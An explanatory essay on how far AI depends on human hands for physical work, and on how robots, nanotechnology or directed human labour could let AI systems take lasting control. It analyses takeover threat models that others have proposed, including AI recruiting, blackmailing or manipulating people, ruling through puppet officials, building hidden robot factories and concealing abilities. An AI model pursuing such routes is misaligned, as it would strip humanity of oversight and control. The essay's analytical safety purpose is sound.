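# Robots, Nanotechnology and Human Control of Physical Power

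## What is physical power, and what do human hands still supply?

Physical power is the ability to bring about or prevent changes in the material world, including by force. A state has it through its soldiers, police and engineers, and a mining company has it through its crews and excavators. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have little of it so far. They write software, prove theorems and work for hours on a computer without help, but people pour the concrete for the data centre and replace the pump when the cooling fails. Software already drives taxis and steers welding arms, but it still depends on human hands for most physical work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research organisation for robot safety, overstate this slightly when they write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands".

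Researchers disagree about how long physical power will depend on human hands and what kind of machine would end that dependence. Much of their interest comes from the possibility of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against humans' will. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of work on AI risk, describes current systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands" and notes that the most dangerous physical actions need several people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse an order and technicians can walk out, but an army of machines that maintained itself would remove that check, whether a human or an AI commanded it.

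### Three senses of physical capacity

Claims that machines have overtaken human physical capacity, or soon will, can mean three different things. The first and simplest is raw power and force, measured in watts and newtons. The second is skilled handling of objects, such as finding the right cable in a crowded duct, stripping it without nicking the core, and noticing that the wall is damp. The third is the ability to reproduce the whole productive system, including ore extraction, power stations, and the machine tools that cut parts for more machine tools.

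Any of these can exist without the others. A hydroelectric dam has immense force but no skill. A watchmaker has great skill but only about as much power as a light bulb. Some bacteria copy all their machinery within hours, but they exert almost no force and can make little except more bacteria. Only the world economy as a whole combines all three, and it does so with people involved at nearly every step. Economists measure the reproductive sense with the self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest yearly growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its output.

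### Muscle compared with engines

A rough calculation shows how little of the world's physical power comes from human bodies. A person can sustain 50 to 100 watts of exertion, with 75 a reasonable average, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. UN News (2026) reports a projected world unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent, or 186 million people, which implies that about 3.6 billion have jobs. If we generously assume that all of them dig, haul or hammer for eight hours a day, every day of the year, each delivers an average of 25 watts over the full 24 hours. By comparison, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

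- Muscle: 3.6 billion workers × 25 watts ≈ 90 billion watts, or 0.09 terawatts.
- Energy supply: 600 exajoules ÷ 31.5 million seconds in a year ≈ 19 terawatts.

The energy supply is about 200 times larger, but the muscle figure counts work delivered, while the energy figure counts fuel before it is burned. In a foreword to the same review, the think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Subtracting that leaves some 6 terawatts, about 70 times the muscle figure, and part of the remainder is heat for homes and furnaces, which does not replace muscle work. But the muscle figure is also far too high, since most of the 3.6 billion workers do not haul things all day. An exact ratio for motion alone would require more data, but corrections seem unlikely to close the gap. According to Smil (2017), in *Fossil-Fueled Civilization*, a single Boeing 747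 develops up to about 120 megawatts, so 750 of them at full power would match the whole hypothetical workforce.

People have long used other sources of force to do physical work, starting with draft animals. Visualizing Energy reports that a strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand and about 65 with a pair of oxen. Waterwheels, steam engines and diesels followed, but Smil (2017) points out in *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels* that human and animal muscle remained the main source of mechanical power for most of humanity until the middle of the twentieth century. Machines have supplied most of the raw force for decades without holding physical power, so force alone does not decide who holds it.

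Draft animals and engines supplied power, but people still had to control them. Smil compares a farmer on the Great Plains in 1900, who controlled about 5 kilowatts by holding the reins of six horses, with a great-grandson a century later, who controlled more than 250 kilowatts of diesel power from a tractor cabin. Each worked alone, though the great-grandson controlled about fifty times as much power.

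Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asks in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence what would happen to food production if no human could do any farm work. Output would fall by 100 per cent, because no one would operate the combine harvesters. She guesses that taking away the machines and keeping the people would cut output by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other, so machines' enormous share of the world's physical power is almost no evidence of whether they could manage alone.

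Engineers have also handed over control in places where they could arrange the surroundings to suit a machine. The Japanese high-speed trains between Tokyo and Osaka have kept their distance from one another automatically since the line opened in 1964. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee says that a fixed robot in a factory can often do nine-tenths of a task if a person sets the box of parts down beside it. People still supply the remaining tenth, which is skilled control of motion in places that nobody has arranged for a machine, and a response when something unplanned happens.

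For that reason, watts are a poor unit for the questions that follow, and full-time human workers are a better one. Physical capacity here means the number of full-time workers it would take to do the physical work that a population of people or machines can do in a year. A crane that can lift as much as ten thousand workers counts only as the number of workers whose jobs it could take over.

### The manual work behind AI

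AI itself shows how much of this work remains. Running a large model takes chips, buildings to house them, electricity, cooling and cables, and each has its own chain of suppliers. An earlier issue of Planned Obsolescence describes the main links. People have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. They also have to build the data centres and power stations. Everything wears out, so even an AI population that never grew would need constant repairs to keep running.

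The chip industry employs few people for its importance. Regional headcounts from the SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of the industry's trade association, add up to about 2.2 million people, about 700,000 of them in China. The foundation expects the industry to need 2.6 million by 2030. New plants add to the demand for technicians. McKinsey and the foundation estimate that the current building programme in the United States will require about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030, including 73,000 technicians and 104,000 engineers, according to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*.

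Much of what these people know exists nowhere in writing. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong if those settings are off. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could recover the rest by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for tasks inside a chip plant, where automation is lucrative. It is weaker for the thousands of dull jobs upstream, because the reward for automating any one of them is small. For those jobs, her argument relies on robots general enough to pick up new work as it comes.

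Energy employs far more people. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million workers in 2024. Over half work in what the agency calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, compared with a quarter in the wider economy. Employers struggle to fill these roles, and more than half of the roughly 700 firms, unions and educators in the agency's survey reported critical hiring bottlenecks. AI has so far done little to ease the shortage, because construction, operation and maintenance consist mostly of manual tasks for which it is not yet well suited. The IEA's total includes copper and lithium mining, vehicle manufacturing and the insulation of buildings, so the number of people who keep electricity flowing is smaller than 76 million, and the number who keep AI running is smaller still.

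Cotra guesses that the latter is tens of millions, but she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count. Lee, who disagrees with her about most of the future, accepts that figure for the present. Lee says the number might stay high for a long time because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered across places such as a mine in Chile, a telephone pole and a crawl space with a fibre-optic cable in it. Even if a machine does 99 per cent of the work at each site, a person has to be there for the last 1 per cent.

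### Robots, nanotechnology and a three-stage scheme

Two technologies could in principle fill those gaps. The first is a general-purpose robot, which would do most manual tasks that a person can, without anyone having to build or program it for each one. The idea is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a factory that makes artificial workers. Many current designs are humanoids, which have a roughly human shape so that they can use tools, stairs and workplaces made for people. Companies already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands, though Cotra concedes that they are not very useful yet. Robots don't need a human shape to add to physical capacity, which depends on the whole stock of actuators. An actuator is any part or machine that turns a command into motion, from the motor in a robot's elbow to an excavator.

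Molecular nanotechnology is more speculative. It refers to proposed machines of molecular size that would build products, and copies of themselves, with atomic precision. A nanobot is a free-moving machine of microscopic size or smaller, and in these debates people usually mean one that can copy itself. Small size is attractive because it might let machines copy themselves faster. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and so can take in material faster.

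In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar place robots and nanotechnology in a single sequence. The title refers to the accelerating growth of physical production once machines can build machines that build more machines. They divide this growth into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras, microphones and earpieces, and AI systems watch what they do, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories around what they learn. This needs no new hardware, so it could begin early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would reach roughly ten times today's level, by multiplying a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. After that, the limits of the human body restrict further growth.

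The second stage consists of robot factories that run without people. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large array of different machines in many factories, making parts for one another, to copy itself as a whole, rather than individual robots assembling copies of themselves. Once the whole array can do this, it forms a robot economy, an industrial system in which machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. Its pace is measured by the robot doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots and similar machines takes to double.

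Nanotechnology comes third, when large machines cannot get any faster and industry turns to smaller and smaller ones.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and its stages a schematic, and the sequence deserves that caution. It depends on the assumption that each stage supplies what the next one needs. They allow for an exception, in which AI develops advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion.

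### Two disputes, and why they bear on AI takeover

That exception leads into a dispute over which technology, if any, decides who holds physical power. One side expects the decisive change to come from large numbers of robots. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* takes this position, and one of its alternatives to nanotechnology is a takeover in a world where every household already owns a robot. Another view is that AI might skip most of that robot buildup. Cotra and Lee discuss what Cotra calls a "superintelligence-to-nanobots branch", in which AI systems far more capable than any human direct laboratory work that produces small self-copying machines. Cotra does not think anyone can justify a very low probability for this, while Lee doubts that such discoveries would come quickly. A third possibility is that neither technology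 is decisive, because AI systems could rule through people who keep doing the manual work.

The other dispute is about when machines could match the physical capacity of human workers. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years there will be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human were gone. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

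Both questions are cruxes for AI takeover, meaning that their answers would change one's view of the risk. If a takeover needs hundreds of millions of robots, it also needs mines, factories and years of construction, all of which governments can see, count and regulate. A world with few capable robots would then be fairly safe from takeover. If a well-equipped laboratory is enough, the number of robots is a poor measure of the danger, and safeguards are needed elsewhere, such as at companies that synthesise DNA to order. If AI can govern through human workers, neither a low robot count nor laboratory controls would be very reassuring.

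Timing matters because AI's dependence on people protects them while it lasts. Suppose AI outthinks humans in every field but needs 40 more years to replace electricians. During those decades, people could still seriously threaten it by refusing to work, and researchers would have time to find and correct systems with dangerous aims. If the gap were three years, they would lose most of that time. Forethought also points to rivalry between states, in which a country that led in AI and robotics during a fast industrial explosion could gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. Most of humanity might then lose power even with people still nominally in charge.

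The protection could also weaken long before the last job disappears. An AI system that depends on tens of millions of workers needs the cooperation of much of society. Cotra argues that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern.

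## Could AI take lasting control of the world without robots?

Today's AI systems would not last long if everyone on Earth died. Without people to run and repair the power stations, the electricity would fail. Even with electricity, the graphics processors that run much of today's AI last only about five to seven years, and nobody would be left to make new ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses this dependence on people to argue against the fear that a hostile AI might kill all of humanity without warning, since the AI would also destroy itself.

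AI Impacts admits that this protects people only from an AI that cares about its own future, since some humans kill others and then themselves. Another objection is that an AI able to kill everyone could probably work out how to run a power grid. AI Impacts replies that the AI would be risking its future on skills it had never tried, and that people would notice if it practised first. The second part of this reply is weak, because chip makers and utilities have good commercial reasons to invite AI in, and its practice could look like the work customers paid for. One commenter objects that the piece never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses partial fixes. Even so, an AI would need a working substitute for human hands before it could do without humans, and no such substitute exists yet.

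### Self-sufficient AI and three thresholds

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. To reach it, AI systems and their machinery would have to be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with every human dead. At first they might fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to expand the whole supply chain, from quartz mines to power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

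Under this definition, AI must actually do the work, not just be capable of it. If AI could run a power station through robots but the utility still employed people to run it, the system would fail the test. Cotra likes this feature because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to. She also expects a period in which humans still do odd jobs along the chain and nobody can tell how hard they would be to replace.

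A later issue of Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds along the path, which apply to any sector of the economy. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can first produce anything in it without people. Farming has not reached adequacy, because harvesters do not run without drivers.

*Parity* comes when removing the AIs would slow a sector more than removing the humans. Cotra's main example is AI research, where parity would mean that a leading company would lose more by switching off its AI agents than by sending its researchers home. When she wrote, she thought that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks and that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, though she said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had.

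*Supremacy* is the point at which removing humans would increase output. Chess has already reached this point, since a human with a computer partner can draw against another computer only by deferring to the partner on every move.

Adequacy in AI production falls a little short of self-sufficiency. If chips last six years, an AI population has to replace about a sixth of them each year to stay the same size. An industry without people that could replace only a twentieth would count as adequate, but the stock of chips would shrink by about 70 per cent before levelling off, and by more if the factories wore out too. Supremacy in AI production is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

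### Extinction, rule and disruption

An AI could do great harm long before it has robots. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin points out that an AI without robots could kill everybody, itself included, or become the world's sole ruler by enslaving people and keeping them alive. It needs machinery that runs without humans only if it wants a world without them.

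An AI would need less to disrupt the world temporarily than to take it over, which requires lasting control. It could cause enormous damage with software alone, for example by shutting down payment systems or corrupting shipping records. But people would still hold the power stations and spare parts and could rebuild without the AI, so this would not be a takeover.

AI rule over living humans is the hard case because it can last without the AI being self-sufficient. Cotra herself finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supports the claim that such an AI has a reason to keep people alive. In its model of humans and AI as two interacting populations,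 an AI population that relies entirely on human upkeep cannot do better than the people who supply it, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep expanding while humans decline.

Turchin notes that many readers find both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology unlikely, and the combination even more so, so he asks what an AI could do in a world where neither is possible. In his scenario, the AI first gains power in one country with human help, then builds robots there that build more robots, and only then moves against everyone else. Building the robots is the most dangerous step for the AI, because mines and factories are hard to hide and other states could attack them before they were finished.

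Turchin guesses that this step would take about a year, with chip plants the main difficulty, but he gives no calculation. He also says the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. It is hard to see how anyone could do that in a year inside one country, let alone in secret. The schedule doesn't affect his logical point that AI could become independent of people through ordinary robots as well as through nanotechnology.

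Holden Karnofsky also argues that a takeover would not require superintelligence. His argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* rests on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. If a company trained the first system that could do anything a person working remotely can do, he estimates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and might come to number in the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

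The numbers come from an older forecasting model of Cotra's, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. A bigger problem is that none of these copies can do physical work, and humans could in principle unplug them all. Karnofsky expects AIs to get around this by recruiting human allies, who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. The authorities might find it hard to detect what was happening on a site that officially belonged to humans. He also expects companies to put AI in charge of many robots and vehicles for ordinary business reasons. This makes a decent case that a takeover could begin without the AI having its own robots. But in his story the AIs then start building robots at their hidden headquarters, so he doesn't show that an AI could do without them permanently.

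### People as hands

The simplest way for an AI to get people to work for it is to pay them, which needs no deception if the job looks harmless. Karnofsky also lists manipulation, blackmail and sincere promises, such as better treatment for helpers once the AIs are in charge. Threatening a few people, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies, could give an AI control of many others.

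Political office would give an AI physical power in a similar way, because soldiers and engineers already follow officials' orders. Turchin imagines an AI advising either a puppet who wins an election or a dictator. He thinks this would be hard to do everywhere at once, since each system of government needs its own method. The delay would give other AIs time to capture other countries.

Paid work is the only one of these routes with much public evidence so far. In February 2026 a startup launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid someone to deliver beer. It also reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site, but that number probably overstates the demand. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February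 and found 303, which together offered 12,049 places for workers, exactly the number of jobs the homepage advertised.

About a third of the 303 jobs had come in through software connections instead of the website. We can't tell from this how many of the employers were AIs, because a person can use such a connection and an AI agent can operate a browser. Few of the jobs seem to have led to work. The site marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded anywhere. Yet people had submitted 50,953 applications, and the median advertised pay was $25.

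Little had changed by the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman, of which 48.5 per cent required action in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had cancelled more than half of the 779 tasks. Two rival markets were almost empty. So AI agents were not hiring humans on a large scale, at least in public, though there was no shortage of willing workers. Workers also couldn't reliably tell who was hiring them. In Mehta and Deshkumar's February data, RentAHuman labelled almost every requester as human, including all those that used software connections.

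Shops offer a better test of whether AI can manage people from day to day. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has put them in charge of a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). In August the San Francisco store's AI manager, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the manager had lost track of the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Humans reviewed the dismissal and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

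The Stockholm café's staff have had to supply judgement as well as physical work. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays how the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also mentions a shelf the baristas set up to display the manager's stranger purchases. These small experiments with friendly supervisors show that people will take a job from an AI, but they don't show that an AI could run a power company through its staff.

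### Would AI direction raise output tenfold?

If AI did become good at directing people, it could make them much more productive. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes a version in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for this stage multiplies three rough guesses: a factor of 2 for better individual work, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to ten.

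For the first factor, they cite the pay of American labourers, $13 to $26 an hour, and studies within single firms in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The pay range is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top is twice the bottom but only a third above the midpoint, which is the relevant comparison. The within-firm studies do support a figure near two, and good advice might push people beyond today's best. The second factor is the threefold gap in productivity between top firms and average ones, which is harder to accept as a gain from planning alone. Top firms may also have better machines, locations and workers, and the workers are already counted in the first factor. The last factor requires about as many office workers as manual ones, nearly all of them willing and fit to switch.

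The estimate also adds people and skill without adding machines, which would limit the gain. Suppose labour accounts for 60 per cent of production and machinery for the rest, a common rule of thumb in economics. Twice as many workers, each twice as good, would then raise output to about 2.3 times its current level with the same machines. If better management tripled that, the total would be about seven times. If AI could copy only enough of the top firms' management to double it, the total would be about 4.6 times. Building more machines could raise output further, but that takes time. An increase of roughly five to seven times would still transform the economy, and an AI could achieve it without new robots.

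The third factor consists of adding people, so it wouldn't help an AI that wanted to depend on fewer of them. The other two multiply to six, so if keeping AI running takes 30 million workers today (which would fit Cotra's guess of tens of millions), AI direction might cut that to 5 million at best. The AI would still need the cooperation of a workforce the size of a small country's.

### How many people, and what do they know?

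Cotra and Lee disagree about how much further that number could fall. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people with head cameras and earpieces might sustain an AI population long before robots could do everything. Lee accepts the principle and thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots match people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. But he rejects the figure of a thousand. If so few bodies were enough, he says, the AI could make do with bad humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

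Cotra then explained that she meant thousands of people doing the jobs that millions of robots couldn't. Lee still said no, because so many of the remaining jobs are scattered, though he couldn't say whether the right number was millions or hundreds of millions.

The number of people matters less if anyone can do the job, so the unwritten knowledge of people such as Lee's chip specialists matters a lot. Lee suspects that the routine tasks in chip plants are already automatic and that the plants need people mainly to fix machines, so he doubts that removing them would make a plant much faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suggests that the hard part may be moving Taiwanese expertise to new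 places.

If he is right, that seems to help Cotra's case. Capturing know-how is worth a great deal of money when a shortage of it delays new plants. AI-directed labour would be a good way to capture it, since the workers would wear cameras and microphones all day. An AI that learned from those recordings could then guide a beginner through the same repair. Lee's objection is stronger for rare faults, which may not occur while anyone is recording, and for manual skills that take practice. As AI Impacts notes, most humans have good hands and still need a long time to learn a trade.

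### Can people withhold their work?

As long as AI needs human workers, they can threaten to stop working. Mohseni (2026) models this bargaining power in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If humans get enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the AI is fully productive. If they get less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of that level. When θ is 0, the AI can do nothing without people, and when θ is 1, it doesn't need them.

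AI also makes resources more useful to humans, so they need only a share *x* of the total to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose that this share is also enough to sustain their labour. An AI that cares nothing for people will compare what it gets with them and without them. If it gives them *x*, it keeps 1 − *x* of its full output. If it takes everything and does without them, it gets θ. A deal that leaves both sides better off is therefore possible only if

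θ < 1 − *x*

In Mohseni's model, *x* is one-fifth if AI lets humans produce five times as much from the same resources. The deal is then possible until the AI can reach 80 per cent of its full output alone. A completely independent AI would accept it only if a conflict with humans would reduce its output by more than a fifth.

People may not get such a deal even when it exists. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI. In Mohseni's example of AI growing steadily more capable, humans fall below their old standard of living while the AI still needs them, because its bargaining power rises before that need ends. Most of his results also treat humans as a single party, which overstates their bargaining power. Real workers would have to agree to strike and then hold out while the AI offered each of them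 a private deal.

Workers would first have to know that an AI was in control, and an AI that ruled through a president or an ordinary company would look like any other president or company. Some people would prefer the AI to their human rivals. A strike that cut off the electricity would stop the data centres, but also water pumps and hospitals, and the strikers' families would suffer along with everyone else.

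A strike at the chip plants would harm the public less, and a few thousand specialists might be enough, but it would work slowly. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI would lose a sixth of its stock each year and still have half of it after three years. It could use that time to train replacements for the strikers. AI Impacts points out that an AI would have to win over all the relevant people, across many countries, which is harder than persuading a chosen few. That difficulty helps humans keep control while the necessary workers number in the millions. A small group can organise more easily, but an AI can also bribe or threaten its members more easily.

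The economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a hostile superintelligence would have reasons not to take everything. If several such AIs competed, people could flee from the greediest. A single, patient AI that ruled everyone would take only part of what people made, because ruined subjects produce less. And since no AI can steal goods that don't exist yet, if people threatened to produce only enough for subsistence, an AI that wanted more would do better to pay them in advance.

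This is a good argument against extinction for as long as human output is worth having, but a much weaker one against takeover. Thompson calls the patient ruler a rational autocrat, and rule by one would be the lasting control over living humans that Cotra and Turchin have in mind. Feudal lords lived off their serfs' work, yet most serfs stayed serfs. The threat to produce only for subsistence also requires an entire population to accept poverty together, even though anyone who defected would be rewarded.

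Timing makes a strike even harder. Mohseni draws on research into the causes of war, which finds that a side growing in power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The declining side may therefore do best to act early. For people facing AI, that would mean withholding work while the systems still seemed useful and obedient, when few workers would see a reason to strike.

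## Would nanotechnology be a shortcut past robots or a later stage of them?

A strike threatens an AI only if the AI needs something the strikers make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a smart enough AI would not need people for long. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that such a system, with a moderately good way to influence the world, could "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His usual example is molecular nanotechnology. He calls it a lower bound because he thinks existing analysis shows it is physically possible, and a superintelligence might find something better.

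Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer version in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They rely on Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), the classic engineering study of molecular machines. By their account, machines like Drexler's could double in number every hour, using sunlight for power and air as raw material, and could combine into larger structures such as power plants. Sceptics such as the blogger titotal, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), question whether anyone could build such machines, and whether they would come before or after robots matters only if someone can.

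### What a shortcut would remove

Robots need mines and factories, which make Turchin's AI easy to spot and attack. Nanotechnology might need little more than a laboratory, which would be hard for inspectors and satellites to detect. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, warned in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that nanotechnology could let people produce new weapons quickly and cheaply with "an extremely small manufacturing base".

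Governments would also have less time to respond. If robots double once a year, a government that takes six months to agree on a response will face about 40 per cent more of them. Nanobots that double once an hour would multiply 256-fold in eight hours. Yudkowsky imagines that they could spread unnoticed and then kill everyone "within the same second". That would leave nobody to learn from a failed first attempt, which is part of why he insists that developers must get a dangerous system's goals right the first time.

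Workers would also lose their bargaining power, but only if the nanobots could do more than kill. If an AI released machines that could only copy themselves and attack people, it would soon face the power cuts AI Impacts describes. The machines would also have to run power plants and make computers to reach the self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee debate. Yudkowsky and Soares have such general machines in mind. GiveWell thought someone would have to design self-copying machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether that was possible.

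Nanotechnology would be just as decisive if humans controlled it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would give its first user a permanent advantage over all rivals, even if that user were only a few months ahead. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives an example of what a well-behaved AI would have to do to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one: destroy all the world's graphics processors with nanomachines. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. But a company that could do it could also force its terms on every government.

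### Would more ordinary AI get there first?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that Yudkowsky's story would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to give it the right goals, but he thinks the story is very unlikely in the real world. By the time an AI can overpower humans with nanotechnology, he expects other AI systems to have either killed people "in more boring ways" or radically advanced human research.

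One of his reasons is that companies train AI systems by rewarding them for doing impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities, as an AI planning a surprise would have to. So before any AI can develop nanotechnology, another should have openly done something slightly less impressive.

The two also disagree about how an AI would acquire the skill. Yudkowsky argues that people can't let an AI learn to build nanotechnology by failing a million times, so it would have to learn on cheap, safe tasks and transfer those abilities to a very different one. Christiano expects AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, which would involve many humans at first. Such a project would be much easier to monitor than a single system working alone.

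Christiano's argument is stronger against a surprise than against nanotechnology itself. If earlier AI systems speed up research, molecular machines might arrive sooner, but several companies and governments would probably know about the work and could prepare defences. He also sees a good chance of an abrupt AI coup, and expects less than a year between AI that only does research and "killer robots everywhere". That seems very fast for factories. If they take several years, there will be a longer period when AI is brilliant at research but robots are still scarce, which is when a shortcut would be most useful to an AI.

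Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, thinks nanobots deserve much more attention than most people give them, but he treats Yudkowsky's story as an upper bound on how fast things could go after superintelligence. His main guess relies on factories, which he thinks could be making a billion humanoid robots a year about a year after superintelligence arrives. In the version he gave Rodriguez, superintelligences in a data centre steer today's best robots as they weld, screw and build. On that schedule, nanotechnology would have to be ready within months of superintelligence to be a shortcut.

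Yudkowsky and Soares no longer base their public case on molecular manufacturing. They deliberately left it out of the takeover story in their book, and in the supplement they write that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology existed. They add that a superintelligence's first move might be something else, and that early smarter-than-human systems might not get near the physical limits. They still expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful as molecular manufacturing.

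Robert Freitas, who writes on medical uses of nanotechnology, once calculated that self-copying machines living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in under three days and consume the biosphere as they spread. He presented this as the fastest possible case. Yudkowsky and Soares now call it a middling figure because they think he was wrong to assume that each machine would need heavy radiation shielding. They write that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, but is almost surely not three years. The uncertainty matters because thirty days might leave time for a desperate response, while three hours would leave no time for any.

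### The case for robots first

Robots have a large advantage over nanotechnology because engineers already know roughly how to make them. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, argues in *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* (2026) that an AI able to do most remote work could also learn to operate robots, and that existing types of machine could do most of the routine work of heavy industry. He leaves automated scientific discovery out of the argument because making more machines from an existing design requires no new discoveries. He expects production at scale to take only a few years once the designs exist.

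Developing nanotechnology would require new discoveries, which would require experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that most of the work is thinking and that testing would not take long. Forethought notes that progress in some technologies may not speed up until an industrial explosion is under way, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments. If nanotechnology is one of these, robots would come first, because they would build and staff the laboratories.

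A superintelligence could choose its experiments better than humans do, so it would need fewer of them. But it would still have to wait for each result, and a design that copies itself outdoors has many more ways to fail than one that works once under a microscope. I put more weight on these obstacles than Yudkowsky and Soares do. However, they suggest a delay of unknown length, and a delay of months would be too short to support the robots-first view.

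### Why small machines copy themselves faster

Forethought's sequence puts nanotechnology after robots because of the speed that smaller machines would add. Suppose an engineer shrinks a machine to a tenth of its length in every direction, and its parts keep moving at the same speed. Each motion covers a tenth of the distance, so it takes a tenth of the time. The surface through which the machine takes in material falls to a hundredth, but its weight falls to a thousandth, so it can take in its own weight ten times as quickly. If *L* is the machine's length, then

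time to process its own weight ∝ *L*³ ÷ *L*² = *L*

Binder estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. If doubling time shrinks in proportion to the length of the machinery, an industry with everything built at a fifth of the length would double in about ten weeks.

Many processes don't follow the rule. A chemical reaction at a given temperature and concentration takes as long in a thimble as in a vat. Small furnaces lose heat faster relative to the amount they hold, and magnetic motors get weaker relative to their weight as they shrink. The time a machine needs to copy its instructions depends on their length, and a machine that can build anything needs a lot of instructions.

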